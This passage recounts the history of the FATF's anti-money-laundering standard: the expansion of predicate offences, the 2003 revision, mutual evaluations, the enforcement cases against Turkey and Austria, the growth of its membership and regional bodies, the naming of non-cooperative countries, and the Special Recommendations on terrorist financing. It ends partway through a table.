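The 1990 text required countries to criminalise the laundering of drug money, but only to consider doing so for the proceeds of other crimes. This made the standard narrower than the Basel principles, which covered the proceeds of any crime, as the Commonwealth Secretariat notes. Governments were more cautious about creating a criminal offence than about banking principles, which carried no criminal penalties. The Vienna Convention also gave them agreed wording only for drugs.

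By 1992 the restriction to drug money looked difficult to defend. The FATF found that people laundered the proceeds of customs and bank fraud in practically the same ways as drug money, and that the same criminal organisations were often involved. Different lists of predicate offences could also lead one country to refuse another's request for bank records. Very few members had extended their laundering offences beyond drugs, and the FATF's evaluators suggested that France and Britain do so.

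Laundering laws that covered only drug money were also hard for prosecutors to use, because they might be able to prove that cash came from crime but not that it came from drugs. A defendant could then do better by suggesting that the money came from fraud than by claiming it was legal.

Estimates of the problem had also widened. In the World Bank note *Money Laundering and International Efforts to Fight It*, Scott (1995) estimated very roughly that $300 billion to $500 billion in proceeds from serious crime in general, excluding tax evasion, was laundered each year.

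In 1996 the FATF made it a firm recommendation that each country extend its money laundering offence to serious crimes, but it let each country decide which crimes were serious. A government could add a handful of offences, leave out bribery or fraud, and argue that it had complied.

The FATF closed most of that gap in 2003. Countries could still choose to include all crimes, draw up a list, set a threshold such as a maximum sentence of more than one year in prison, or combine these methods. Whichever they chose, they had to include a range of offences from each of 20 categories, among them fraud, corruption, extortion, environmental crime and insider trading. The corrupt official who moved bribes through the restaurant and the shell company would now be laundering money under the law of any country that met the standard. In 2012 the FATF added tax crimes as a 21st category, which also removed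 much of the basis for the excuse it had dealt with in the 1999 note.

### The revision of 2003

The second revision was much larger than the first. The FATF published a consultation paper in May 2002 and invited comments from non-members, the financial industry and other businesses that the new rules might affect. Members adopted the revised standard in Berlin in June 2003.

The biggest change for banks was in customer identification. Under the 1990 text, a bank had to look for the person behind a customer only if it doubted that the customer was acting on its own behalf. The dealer's shell company could open an account if its papers gave the bank no reason for doubt. From 2003 banks had to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and take reasonable steps to verify who that was. They also had to understand the purpose of the account and keep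 checking whether its use made sense.

The FATF added special rules for foreign politicians and senior officials. A bank should establish where such a customer's wealth came from and get approval from its senior management before opening an account. A Swiss bank that followed these rules would have had to ask Ferdinand Marcos where his wealth came from long before he tried to withdraw his money.

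The FATF also extended the standard to casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, accountants, lawyers, notaries, and firms that set up companies and trusts. In 1992, covering lawyers had been too contentious even for an interpretative note. Now lawyers had to identify clients and report suspicions when they handled certain transactions for them, such as buying property or creating a company. They did not have to report what they learned under professional secrecy or legal privilege. To get agreement, the FATF again used flexible wording, which let each country decide how far those protections reached.

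### The price of agreement in nine months

Critics of the first text can point out that much of it required little. When it was evaluated in 1992, Australia complied with 39 of the 40 recommendations. Its system was unusually thorough, but a country with a much weaker one could have scored fairly close to that. A government could permit banks to report, receive almost no reports and truthfully say that it had carried out Recommendation 16. Such claims were even easier to make in the first self-assessment, where members only had to answer yes or no on whether they had carried out each item or intended to.

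The FATF called the 1990 text "the best possible result that could be achieved at that time". On reporting, the circumstances support this claim. The group had nine months and needed every government's consent, and two years later some members still prohibited the reporting that the strongest version would have made compulsory. A smaller group would not necessarily have done better, since it would still have included Canada.

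It is less clear that the weaker wording helped countries move towards stronger rules. The rules on reporting and predicate offences did become firm, but by then European law required most members to introduce reporting, and evaluators kept asking for broader offences. There was no similar pressure for central reporting of large cash transactions, and in 1996 and again in 2003 the FATF still asked countries only to consider it. Most members may have concluded that it was not worthwhile, in which case the tentative wording spared them a rule they did not want. On cash at borders, the FATF moved from study in 1990 to a firm rule only in October 2004, as part of its work on terrorist financing.

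The FATF also leaves some flexibility by design, and still expects countries to apply its standard "through measures adapted to their particular circumstances". Countries with different legal systems can reach a similar result by different methods, such as a list of crimes or a threshold. But the choice between permitting and requiring reports determined whether the police would hear about the restaurant at all.

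Reaching agreement in 1990 therefore meant that reporting remained optional under the standard for six years, and that thirteen years passed before the FATF named the crimes every country had to cover. The drafters might have shortened both delays by setting a date to reconsider the weaker items, but they had little reason to think of it because the leaders had not yet decided whether the FATF would exist after April.

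## Checking whether members comply

In July 1990, the G7 leaders extended the task force for a second year and asked it to assess progress on the Forty Recommendations. It had no inspectors, so it began by asking its members to evaluate their own compliance.

### Self-assessment

For the first self-assessment, in 1991, each government filled in a grid with one letter per recommendation: A if it had carried out the measure, B if it planned to, and C if it had no plans to. The answers were hard to compare. If banks in two countries identified their customers only under a voluntary agreement, one government might consider this enough and enter an A, while the other might want a law first and enter a B. The FATF considered the answers subjective and declined to publish them. In its next annual report, it conceded that the method had not produced "a very informative or objective picture" of progress.

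There was a case for secrecy at this stage, because a government that expected newspapers to publish its answers would have had a reason to report a B instead of a C. But secrecy also prevented anyone outside the group from challenging a doubtful A.

The working groups then wrote a longer questionnaire, which asked how and to what extent each government had carried out a recommendation. Every member answered it in 1991–92, and the groups' chairs put the answers into a table that only members could see. Governments still interpreted the questions differently, and this problem was never fully solved. In the late 1990s, more members appeared to comply with the duty to find out who was behind an account than with the simpler duty to identify the customer. In its review of 1992 to 1999, the FATF called this result anomalous and suspected that the count of compliant members included members that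 had marked a recommendation as not applicable.

Self-assessment took little effort, so the FATF repeated it every year. To get more reliable results, it needed someone other than the government concerned to examine the evidence.

### The mutual evaluation procedure

The members agreed in April 1991 to examine one another. In June their ministers extended the FATF for at least three years and put self-assessment and mutual evaluation first among its tasks. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other members examine one member's system, and the whole group discusses and approves their report. The FATF's new secretariat at the OECD was too small to employ independent inspectors, who might have been stricter. Governments were probably also more willing to show their weaknesses to officials whose own countries would be examined too.

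The FATF settled the procedure at a meeting on 24 and 25 September 1991. According to the FATF, an evaluation went through these steps:

1. The president of the FATF chose which members to examine in the coming year, on the advice of a steering group.
2. After consulting the member concerned, the president picked at least three examiners from at least two countries.
3. The member answered a standard questionnaire about its system.
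4. The examiners visited the country and held interviews.
5. The secretariat wrote a confidential draft report from the examiners' assessments and sent it to the member.
6. The legal and financial working groups debated the draft together, with a few selected members leading the discussion.
7. The secretariat revised the report and the plenary approved it.
8. The FATF published a summary in its annual report and kept the full report confidential.

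Each team had a legal expert, a financial expert and a law enforcement expert. Almost every visit lasted three working days, which the examiners spent with ministries, bank supervisors, police, customs officers and bankers. They had enough time to collect the basic facts, but usually not enough to compare their impressions at the end.

The member being evaluated had some influence at nearly every stage. It was consulted about the examiners, drew up the agenda for the visit and commented on the draft. In the second round of evaluations, the examiners and the member agreed on the wording of every report before the plenary debated it, sometimes after more than a day of talks on the sidelines. Governments could hardly reject a report whose text they had accepted, but the bargaining must have softened some of the criticism. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because almost all the full reports stayed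 confidential. The FATF knew of only two members that had released theirs, Ireland and the Netherlands, which did so because their freedom of information rules would probably have required it.

### The four volunteers

France volunteered to go first, and examiners visited in January 1992. Sweden, the United Kingdom and Australia also volunteered, and the FATF published summaries on all four that June.

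The French system was based on a law of July 1990 and a new unit, TRACFIN, which received and analysed reports of suspicious transactions. The examiners admired the system's design but thought it was too new to judge firmly whether it worked. Sweden had seen no need for specific measures against money laundering until recently. The FATF recommended more training for bank staff and more effort to trace and confiscate laundered assets, and concluded that Sweden was taking the matter seriously.

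In the United Kingdom, the examiners found that banks and the police cooperated well, but that launderers were making more use of bureaux de change, which nobody regulated. The evaluation left out Britain's dependent territories, although the FATF noted in the same annual report that members' territories included some of the more significant offshore centres. Australia had only one recommendation left to meet, ratifying the Vienna Convention, which it expected to do later that year.

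The FATF described both the British and French systems as possible models and called Australia a "learning laboratory", although Britain and Australia disagreed about central reporting of large cash transactions. The examiners could check each system against the recommendations, but they had no way to tell which one caught more criminal money.

The four governments volunteered, which spared the FATF an argument about who should go first. France had just chaired the group for two years, so other members would have found it awkward to refuse an examination it had accepted. The FATF also learned from these first cases that examiners needed written guidance to judge every country equally strictly.

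The first four countries evaluated had volunteered, and countries with good systems had more reason to do so. The FATF concluded from these evaluations that members had either largely carried out the recommendations or were well on the way. Although Sweden had weaknesses, four volunteers were still poor evidence about the other 22 governments. The FATF had hoped to examine all of them by mid-1994 but did not finish until June 1995.

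### Two rounds of evaluations

The first-round reports were short, averaging 12 to 14 pages, and the FATF had agreed that they should encourage members rather than criticise them. A country with few laws could escape criticism by showing that it intended to pass some. The FATF later thought that a stricter approach might have been better in the longer term.

The average report identified about ten deficiencies or possible improvements. Examiners most often asked for better training and guidelines for financial businesses. They also told eight members to extend the laundering offence to more crimes. When examiners returned about four years later, they found that members had carried out roughly half of the suggestions. Some governments had acted on about 10 per cent and others on up to 90 per cent. Governments that had not acted on a suggestion disagreed with it, faced constitutional or other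 legal obstacles, or had run out of time.

Half is a respectable share for confidential advice that no government had to follow, but in this count a training course for bank staff has the same weight as a new criminal offence.

The second round ran from February 1996 to June 1999. Most members had laws by then, so the examiners concentrated on whether those laws worked. The reports grew to between 22 and 26 pages and became more direct. Some governments seem to have introduced measures because examiners were coming, a sign that they cared about the result. The secretariat was unsure whether to include these measures in the report.

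When the FATF reviewed the two rounds, it was generally satisfied with the procedure but identified several failures. One was that a few members did much of the examining. In the first round, the United States supplied 13 examiners, the United Kingdom nine and France eight, while Ireland, Singapore, Spain and Turkey supplied none. Every member took part in the second round, but eight sent only one examiner each. Smaller members had less expertise to spare, but the imbalance gave officials from a few large countries an outsized part in deciding what counted as good practice.

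Delays were another problem. Governments handed over piles of documents during the visit, when the examiners had no time to read them. Some examiners then took months to send in comments that the secretariat had wanted within a few weeks.

The plenary debates also deteriorated. At the start of the second round, members spent about half a day on each report, and many delegations asked questions. From February 1998 they discussed four reports at each meeting, for two hours or less each. The FATF found that the discussions had become "somewhat formal and less productive". This was a serious weakness because the FATF relied on peer pressure, much of which came from members having to answer questions in front of each other.

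The most basic failure was a lack of statistics. Few governments could say how many prosecutions had begun with a suspicious transaction report, or how quickly they answered foreign requests for help. Britain could report its response time, which averaged ten months. The second round was supposed to measure effectiveness, but in most cases the examiners could not reach firm conclusions about it.

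### What the compliance figures show

Members changed their laws. By mid-1992, all but two governments had signed the Vienna Convention, but only ten had ratified it. Slightly more than half of the members had specific laws against laundering drug money. Only about a quarter required reports of suspicious transactions, and about half allowed a bank that reported a customer to warn that customer, who could then move the money.

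By 1998, 23 of the 26 governments had ratified and implemented the Convention, and all 26 had made laundering drug money a crime. By the end of 1999, only Switzerland had not ratified the Convention, although it had implemented the parts on laundering. The table uses FATF figures for the 26 member governments.

| | 1993 | 1994 | End of 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members that criminalised laundering drug money | 15 | 23 | 26 |
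| Members that criminalised laundering the proceeds of other serious crimes | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Average number complying with each mandatory recommendation on international cooperation | 13 | 18 | about 22 |
| Average number complying with each mandatory financial recommendation | 10 | 16 | about 20 |

The increase after 1994 is more impressive than it looks, because the FATF was applying stricter criteria by then. But only 20 members complied fully on customer identification in 1999, with no noticeable improvement since 1997. The FATF suspected this was partly because it now also counted bureaux de change and money transfer companies, which governments had traditionally supervised very little.

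It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from the evaluations. The largest jump, between 1993 and 1994, happened during the first round, but it also followed the deadline in the European directive, which applied to most members. Japan and Singapore are better evidence, since the directive did not bind them. Both had limited their laundering offences to drug money. The plenary discussed Japan's second evaluation in June 1998 and Singapore's in February 1999, and required both to report back. In the second half of 1999, both passed laws extending the offences to money from other serious crimes. They may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests the evaluations helped.

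A larger limitation is that these figures mostly count laws. Japan had had a law against laundering drug money since 1992, but its authorities received only 13 suspicious transaction reports in 1998, so few for an economy of its size that the police were learning almost nothing from the banks. British authorities received 14,129 that year. Japan's total rose to 1,059 in 1999. A large number of reports does not prove that a system works, because banks may be reporting harmless customers to protect themselves.

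The available figures show modest results. Outside the United States, prosecutors seldom used the laundering offence. Even in Britain, whose system the FATF had praised, courts made only 1,243 confiscation orders in drug cases in 1998. The orders were worth £22.3 million, and the authorities recovered £10.5 million, or about $17 million. That sum is small compared with the FATF's 1990 estimate of $85 billion a year, and would remain so under any plausible correction to that weak estimate.

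Besides enabling confiscation, the rules may deter criminals or make laundering more expensive. But the FATF still had no sound estimate of total laundering to measure these effects against. It tried again to produce one in 1996–97, found that it lacked enough data, and set up another group to work out a method, according to the FATF's *Annual Report 1996-1997* (1997).

### Steps against members that fell short

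When the first evaluations began, the FATF had not decided what to do about a member that ignored its report. By 1994 it was asking some members for progress reports. In September 1995 it agreed on a formal policy for members that did not comply with the 1990 recommendations. It reasoned that it could not ask other countries to do what some of its own members had failed to do.

The policy had five steps. First, the member had to report regularly on its progress. The FATF president could then write to the responsible ministers, and after that the FATF could send a high-level mission to the country. The fourth step was a public statement that the member did not sufficiently comply, and the fifth was suspension from the FATF until it did.

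The public statement had force because of Recommendation 21, under which financial institutions should pay special attention to business with people and companies from countries that do not sufficiently apply the standard. If a transaction has no apparent economic or lawful purpose, the institutions should examine it and record their findings in writing. A statement could therefore make foreign business slower and more expensive for a country's banks and companies, even if no government imposed a formal penalty.

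Most cases ended at the first step. In the first round, New Zealand, Aruba and the Netherlands Antilles only had to send progress reports, while Greece also received a letter from the president. Only Turkey and Austria forced the FATF to go further.

### Turkey

The plenary discussed Turkey's first evaluation in February 1995. Turkey had no law against money laundering, and it still had none after progress reports, a letter from the FATF President and a high-level mission. The FATF said much of the delay arose because Turkey often had no government able to pass the necessary laws. Turkey issued a decree on customer identification in August 1996, but by September it was the only member still without a law against money laundering.

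On 19 September 1996, the FATF issued a public statement against Turkey under Recommendation 21. On 19 November, Turkey enacted Law No. 4208, which made it a crime to launder the proceeds of a range of serious offences and allowed the authorities to seize and confiscate those proceeds. The law also created one board to run anti-laundering operations and another to make policy. From 31 January 1997, Turkish banks could no longer issue certificates of deposit that worked as anonymous accounts.

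The FATF lifted the measure assuming that the Turkish cabinet would issue detailed rules for the financial sector within six months. Turkey missed its own legal deadline of 19 May 1997. In June the plenary decided to apply Recommendation 21 again if the rules were not in place by its September meeting. It apparently did not need to, since the FATF later recorded only one public statement against Turkey.

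The August decree suggests that Turkey was already moving before the statement, so the FATF does not deserve all the credit for the law. But 19 months of earlier steps had not produced a law, and Turkey passed one two months after the statement. The FATF probably made the missed deadline more likely by giving up its leverage once the main law had passed. The law also took time to have an effect. Turkish authorities received 20 suspicious transaction reports in the first year for which the FATF had figures and 174 in the second.

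### Austria's anonymous passbooks

Austria was a founding member with a stable government and an established banking system. In 1990 it agreed to a firm recommendation against anonymous accounts, but its banks continued to offer anonymous savings passbooks. These worked much like cash, because the bank did not need to know who owned the money and paid whoever presented the passbook and gave the password. The drug dealer in the restaurant example could have put money into such an account and handed the passbook to a supplier, leaving no bank transfer for investigators to trace.

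These passbooks were popular with ordinary savers, so any government that abolished them risked angering many voters. The FATF took no formal follow-up measures against Austria after the first round. In June 1997, when the plenary discussed the second evaluation, it told Austria to report by February 1998 on how it would remove the deficiencies, particularly the passbooks. The FATF said the passbooks contradicted its recommendation on customer identification.

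Progress reports, a letter and a high-level mission did not get Austria to end its system of anonymous passbooks. In February 1999 the FATF issued a public statement against Austria under Recommendation 21, but this was not enough either. On 3 February 2000 the FATF announced that it would suspend Austria on 15 June unless the government met two conditions. The government had to commit publicly to ending the system by the end of June 2002, and it had to introduce and support a bill that banned new anonymous passbooks and eliminated the existing ones.

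Austria met the conditions, and the FATF agreed in June 2000 that the legislation had removed the problem. If suspended, Austria would have lost its seat in the group, which would have embarrassed a country with a large banking industry. The European Commission was also pressing Austria over the passbooks, so the threat was not the only reason for the change. Still, Austria had resisted the first four steps and gave way once the FATF set a date for the fifth.

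### Equal treatment

The FATF had promised to treat members equally, but it followed up some cases much more firmly than others. It acknowledged that some countries examined early in the first round had failed to comply with a significant number of recommendations and had faced no follow-up. It explained that it expected more of members as time passed. That is reasonable for 1992, but it would not excuse leaving those countries alone for years afterwards.

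No G7 country went beyond the first step in either round. Canada and Japan had to send progress reports after their second evaluations. The United States sent reports voluntarily, although its 1997 evaluation found that it did not fully comply with the recommendations on customer identification and beneficial ownership. Part of the difference in treatment is defensible because the United States prosecuted launderers far more actively than other members, while Turkey had no laundering law and Austria openly allowed what the standard prohibited. But the G7 countries had also created the FATF and supplied many of the examiners, and in the 1990s the FATF never tested whether it could threaten one of them with suspension.

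## Bringing in other countries

The threat of suspension worked on Austria because it was an FATF member, but most countries were not, and a launderer needed only one country with lax banks. In 1992 the FATF noted that criminal cash crossing borders usually went to financial institutions outside the group. It expected a crackdown in one country to soon push laundering into another, "probably nearby".

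The FATF therefore needed many more countries to follow its rules, but it did not want to give most of them a seat.

### Who got a seat

The first enlargement began in 1990–91, when Denmark, Finland, Greece, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Turkey and Hong Kong joined, along with the Gulf Co-operation Council, whose six member states shared one seat. Iceland and Singapore followed in 1991. This brought the FATF's membership to 26 governments and two organisations, including every OECD country of the time.

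In 1992 the FATF announced that it would accept no new members for the time being, "with a view to preserving the efficient functioning of the Task Force". It prided itself on informal procedures and easy consensus, and thought 28 members was close to the most it could manage.

The concern about growing too large was reasonable, because each new member could block decisions and would have to be evaluated. The first round of mutual evaluations took about three and a half years for 26 governments. At that pace, evaluating 200 jurisdictions would have taken about 27 years. But the FATF has since grown to 40 members and still decides by consensus, so it set its maximum too low.

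The halt also suited the existing members. No government from Africa, Latin America or the former Eastern bloc belonged to the FATF, and neither did China or India. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic joined the OECD a few years later but have never become FATF members.

In 1998 the FATF decided to admit a limited number of "strategically important" countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, a candidate had to commit at the political level to carrying out the Forty Recommendations within about three years and to completing a self-assessment every year. It also had to accept mutual evaluations and join its FATF-style regional body, or help found one. Before joining, it needed laws that made it a crime to launder drug money and the proceeds of other serious crimes, and that required banks to identify customers and report suspicions.

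The founding members had not faced the conditions that Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had to meet in 2000. Canada would have failed them because it had no reporting duty until 2001.

| Joined | New members | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | Founding members | 16 |
| 1990–91 | Nine governments and the Gulf Co-operation Council | 26 |
| 1991 | Iceland, Singapore | 28 |
| 2000 | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 31 |
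| 2003 | Russia, South Africa | 33 |
| 2007 | China | 34 |
| 2009–10 | South Korea, India | 36 |
| 2016 | Malaysia | 37 |
| 2018 | Israel | 38 |
| 2019 | Saudi Arabia | 39 |
| 2023 | Indonesia | 40 |

Later candidates were usually observers for a time and went through a mutual evaluation before they became full members. Israel joined in December 2018, after completing its evaluation. Indonesia, which was already an observer by then, joined almost five years later.

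The loose phrase "strategically important" gave the members wide discretion. According to the FATF's anniversary history, they also wanted a better geographic balance. They achieved this only in part, since South Africa is still the only African member.

The FATF had once blacklisted three of its newer members, Russia and Israel in 2000 and Indonesia in 2001. Russia became a member in June 2003, eight months after it came off the list, while Israel waited more than 16 years. Russia already belonged to the G8 (the G7 plus Russia), which probably helped.

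### Regional meetings

The FATF planned to approach non-member countries in three stages. First, a regional conference would introduce the subject. Governments in the region would then form their own group and put pressure on one another. If a country remained a serious problem, individual FATF members would raise the matter directly with its government.

The FATF treated members' overseas territories separately because a government in Paris, London or The Hague already had influence over them. Each sponsoring government sent its territories the recommendations and a self-assessment questionnaire, and asked whether they would endorse the standard. They generally did, as many were small offshore centres that wanted a reputation for clean banking, and endorsement required little of them. The FATF working group responsible evidently had some doubts, because it asked members to make sure that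 territories respected the spirit of the recommendations "as well as the letter".

The first regional meetings took place in 1990 and 1991 in Aruba, Tokyo, Brussels and Abidjan. They had very different results.

The meeting in Aruba was the most productive. Caribbean governments agreed on recommendations for their region and went on to form the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force. The new group held a technical workshop in Jamaica in May 1992 and a meeting of ministers that autumn. Several of its members were lightly regulated tax havens with sophisticated banks, which had already attracted criminal money. The FATF thought they needed better laws, training in recognising complicated schemes, and treaties to help them catch launderers.

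After the meeting in Tokyo, the FATF looked for an Asian organisation that could continue the work. It gave a presentation to SEACEN, a group of South-East Asian central banks, which devoted two sessions of a meeting to money laundering. SEACEN was keen to help, but like the Basel Committee, it could not change criminal law. Governments in the region did not found a dedicated body, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, until 1997.

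The European Commission hosted the Brussels seminar in 1991 for Central and Eastern Europe. Some of the participants were uneasy about making banks report their suspicions to the state. Their countries had only just got rid of governments that kept files on ordinary citizens, and a suspicious transaction report is also a secret report on a citizen who may have done nothing wrong. A year later the FATF still described "mistrust of state interference of any sort" as a key problem in the region. It did not yet regard Eastern Europe as a major centre of laundering, but it expected launderers to arrive once the currencies became convertible. It argued that countries already rebuilding their banks could add safeguards against laundering at the same time.

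The African Development Bank held a discussion on money laundering alongside its annual meeting in Abidjan. The bank had the right membership to spread the standard across Africa, but the FATF found that it had not "shown great enthusiasm". The FATF's assessment of the region helps to explain why. It placed many African countries in a group that did not yet have a laundering problem but might develop one as launderers left other places. A finance minister with more urgent problems had little reason to spend money on that possibility. The FATF concluded that its members would make more progress in Africa by approaching governments one at a time.

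The FATF had done even less in the countries that produced the drugs. In Latin America it relied mainly on the Organization of American States, which was promoting a draft law against money laundering. This was a large gap for a group formed to fight the laundering of drug money, although the FATF believed that most of the money in those countries had already passed through the international financial system.

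### Regional bodies

The table shows how many members each of the nine regional bodies had and how many of those members also had their own seat in the FATF, based on the FATF's membership lists of June 2019.

| Regional body | Members | Also in the FATF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering | 41 | 11 |
| MONEYVAL (Council of Europe) | 34 | 2 |
| Caribbean Financial Action Task Force | 25 | 0 |
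| Middle East and North Africa Financial Action Task Force | 21 | 0 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group | 18 | 1 |
| Financial Action Task Force of Latin America | 17 | 3 |
| Inter-Governmental Action Group against Money Laundering in West Africa | 17 | 0 |
| Eurasian Group | 9 | 3 |
| Task Force on Money Laundering in Central Africa | 7 | 0 |

The regional bodies do most of the work that would have been too much for a large plenary to handle. Besides evaluating their members, they train officials and study how criminals in the region move money. At first each had its own way of checking compliance, so their reports could not be compared. By 2004 all the existing regional bodies had agreed to use the FATF's method, and the IMF and the World Bank were also using it in their own assessments.

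When neighbouring countries evaluate each other, officials in a small region may hesitate to criticise a government that will soon examine theirs. The common evaluation method limits this problem, as does a later rule that lets every jurisdiction in the network comment on a draft report. Any of them can also object to a report's quality or consistency after a plenary has approved it.

The regional bodies have also become associate members of the FATF. They send representatives to its plenary, where they can speak about the standard and evaluations. This gives their member countries representation at the plenary, but each country shares it with as many as 40 others.

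### What outsiders gained

In the early 1990s the main thing the FATF could offer other countries was to find them help. It saw itself as a policy-making body and left technical assistance to others, so it planned to act as a clearing house. A government would assess how money laundering affected it and list what it needed. The FATF would go through the list with that government, find an organisation or member that could help, and later ask both sides how it had gone.

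Several organisations were willing to help. The United Nations drug control programme had about 16 field officers around the world and could train officials, draft laws and supply computers. The IMF could point out weaknesses in a banking system and had access to central bank governors. FATF members were drawing up a register of the expertise each could lend.

The FATF said it should be able to cover every request from non-members, which was optimistic for a group with such a small secretariat. The plan also depended on other organisations, which had their own budgets and priorities. But it was cheap, and the FATF did not have to build an aid agency before approaching a poor country.

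Governments outside the group could also improve their reputations by adopting the standard. If foreign banks trusted a small financial centre, its banks would find it easier to open accounts and move money abroad. This benefit grew as more countries adopted the standard, because a centre that had not done so stood out more.

### What outsiders had no say in

Sixteen members wrote the Forty Recommendations in 1990, and the FATF then asked the rest of the world to endorse them. Non-members could refuse or delay endorsement, but they could not change the text. The FATF took comments from non-members before revising the Recommendations in 2003, and it now says it depends on the regional bodies' input as much as on its own members'. But it also calls itself "the only standard-setting body", and its members make the decisions.

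In June 2019, 169 of the network's 205 jurisdictions had no seat of their own at the FATF. A few were represented through a member organization, such as Poland through the European Commission and Qatar through the Gulf Co-operation Council. The rest were represented only through their regional body.

Reporting suspicious transactions was still optional under the FATF standard when the Brussels seminar met in 1991. When the FATF made it compulsory in 1996, none of the Eastern European governments that had been uneasy about it had a vote. Many of them would have had to introduce the duty anyway, because they wanted to join the European Union, whose directive required it.

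The rules can also suit poor countries badly. Customers must usually prove who they are to open an account, and many poor people and refugees have no identity papers. The FATF acknowledges that this is one of the main obstacles to giving them banking services. It says that its standard allows simpler checks where the risk is low, and it issued guidance on this in 2017. It partly blames countries that apply the rules more strictly than necessary. But a government that fears a bad evaluation has good reason to be too strict, since an evaluator is more likely to criticise it for omitting a check than for leaving poor people without bank accounts.

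The FATF observes that some countries with small financial sectors put employment, education or health care first, sometimes neglecting even basic controls on money laundering. Public pressure changed this, which the FATF counts as a success. The governments concerned might reasonably answer that their priorities were right and that the controls largely benefited richer countries trying to trace criminal money. But corrupt officials often steal from poor countries and hide the money abroad, so these countries also benefit when foreign banks ask where money came from.

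### The debate on lists in 1991

In 1991 the FATF discussed what to do about financial centres that were likely to ignore both the conferences and the offers of help. It rejected a blacklist of uncooperative countries. A narrow majority of members favoured a white list of cooperative ones, but there was no consensus and the FATF dropped the idea.

A white list would have worked in much the same way as a blacklist, though it sounds more polite. If the FATF had named 40 countries in good standing, banks could have drawn their own conclusions about all the others, including countries that nobody had looked at. A blacklist at least requires the FATF to say what a country has done wrong.

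The FATF was also in a poor position to judge any country in 1991. Its examiners had not yet made any country visits, so it would have had to rely on reputation or on what governments said about themselves. Many of its own members had yet to carry out important parts of the standard, which would have made it awkward for them to judge others.

The lack of a list was a problem because Recommendation 21 already assumed that banks knew which countries were deficient. By mid-1992, banks in slightly more than half of the members gave special attention to business with such countries. Without a common list, a bank in Sydney and a bank in Madrid could treat the same offshore centre quite differently, and a launderer could use the less strict bank.

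The FATF fell back on the third stage of its plan. Members chose countries where they thought a direct approach would work and urged them to endorse the recommendations. This spared those countries public embarrassment but gave their governments little reason to hurry.

### Naming countries from 2000

By 2000 the FATF was in a much stronger position, having evaluated its own members twice and used public statements against two of them. In February it published the criteria by which it would judge other countries. That June it reported on 29 countries and territories and named 15 as non-cooperative. One was the Cayman Islands, a British territory whose membership in the Caribbean body had not been enough to keep it off the list. The G-7 Finance Ministers (2000) announced in July that they were telling their banks to look more closely at transactions involving the 15. FATF (2001) reported that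 seven of them had passed most or all of the laws they needed by February 2001. The FATF named eight more countries in 2001 and then reviewed no others under this campaign. The last country came off the list in October 2006, according to the FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*.

The campaign ended even though it was getting results. Hülsse (2008), in *Even clubs can't do without legitimacy*, argues that a club which imposes its rules on outsiders still needs them to accept its right to do so. The named countries had no part in writing or applying the criteria. Many of them did have seats in the IMF and the World Bank, and in 2002 those institutions agreed to test the FATF's method of assessment on condition that the FATF began no new round of naming during the trial. In 2007 the FATF set up a new process that relies mainly on mutual evaluations, which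 both members and non-members undergo. By 2019 a country entered this process if, for example, it fell short on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations, stayed out of its regional body, did not allow timely publication of its evaluation, or was nominated by a FATF member or a regional body. By February 2019 the FATF had reviewed 81 countries and publicly named 69, of which 44 had made the required reforms and left the process. Members are no longer exempt, and in 2021 the FATF put Turkey, a member, on the milder of its two lists.

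## Adding terrorist financing and proliferation financing

When the FATF added Grenada and Ukraine to its list of non-cooperative countries in early September 2001, it had no rules on terrorist financing. By the end of October it had eight, and its members had promised to comply with them by June 2002.

The FATF agreed on its first rules against terrorist financing in seven weeks, but it needed more than five years to agree on a single, narrow rule against proliferation financing. An existing body can take on a new subject much faster than a new body could, because it already has members, staff and procedures. But rules written for one problem may not work on another.

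### From 11 September to the Washington plenary

The United Nations had adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism in 1999, but the treaty needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had only four on 11 September 2001. On 28 September the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged all UN members to make terrorist financing a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets without delay. The resolution did not need ratification because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member.

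The resolution left the details of banking practice open. The finance ministers of the G7 (2001) met in Washington on 6 October. They wanted financial intelligence units to exchange information faster and the IMF to speed up its assessments of offshore centres. They asked the FATF to focus on specific measures against terrorist financing, and welcomed its decision to hold an extraordinary plenary in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

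Governments began freezing terrorist assets before there was a common standard. By 12 October, 66 countries had issued blocking orders and had frozen more than $20 million since the attacks, according to International Information Programs' *Treasury's Taylor on Blocking Terrorist Assets* (2001), a State Department release.

The FATF described work on terrorist financing as "a natural complement to its mandate" in a notice posted by the BFSB, a Bahamian financial industry board, as *FATF meets in emergency session on terrorism* (2001). Paul O'Neill, the US Treasury secretary, gave a more practical reason when he opened the plenary. The FATF had persuaded other countries to change their laws without having any legal power over them, he observed in *Remarks by Paul H. O'Neill United States Secretary of the Treasury*, and the United States wanted it to do so again.

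O'Neill asked for special recommendations on terrorist financing, for self-assessments and action plans from every country by the next plenary, and for regular public reports on results. The delegates adopted the recommendations, but they required self-assessments only from members and invited other countries to join. They also agreed that members would publish the amounts of suspected terrorist money they had frozen. That was a weak measure of results, and O'Neill had just told them that taking action "in and of itself, is not a measure of success".

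Britain expected to need few changes, as in 1989. HM Treasury (2001) welcomed the new rules as a way to bring other members up to the British level.

The delegates expanded the FATF's mission themselves at a two-day meeting. If the FATF had been based on a treaty, its members might have had to amend the treaty and ratify the amendment first.

### The eight Special Recommendations and the ninth

The FATF was already reviewing the Forty Recommendations and would not finish until 2003, so it put the new rules in a separate text, the Special Recommendations. The State Department's copy, International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001), contains the eight adopted in October 2001. The table also includes the ninth, from 2004, and shows where all nine mainly appear in the current standard.

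| Special Recommendation | What each country should do | Main place since 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Ratify the 1999 convention and carry out the UN resolutions, particularly 1373 | 6 and 36 |
| II | Make it a crime to finance terrorism, and treat that crime as a predicate offence | 5 |
| III | Freeze terrorists' assets without delay, and be able to confiscate them | 4 and 6 |
| IV | Require banks and other covered businesses to report suspected links to terrorism | 20 |
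| V | Help other countries' investigations and deny suspects a safe haven | 37–40 |
| VI | License or register everyone who transmits money, and apply the rules for banks to them | 14 |
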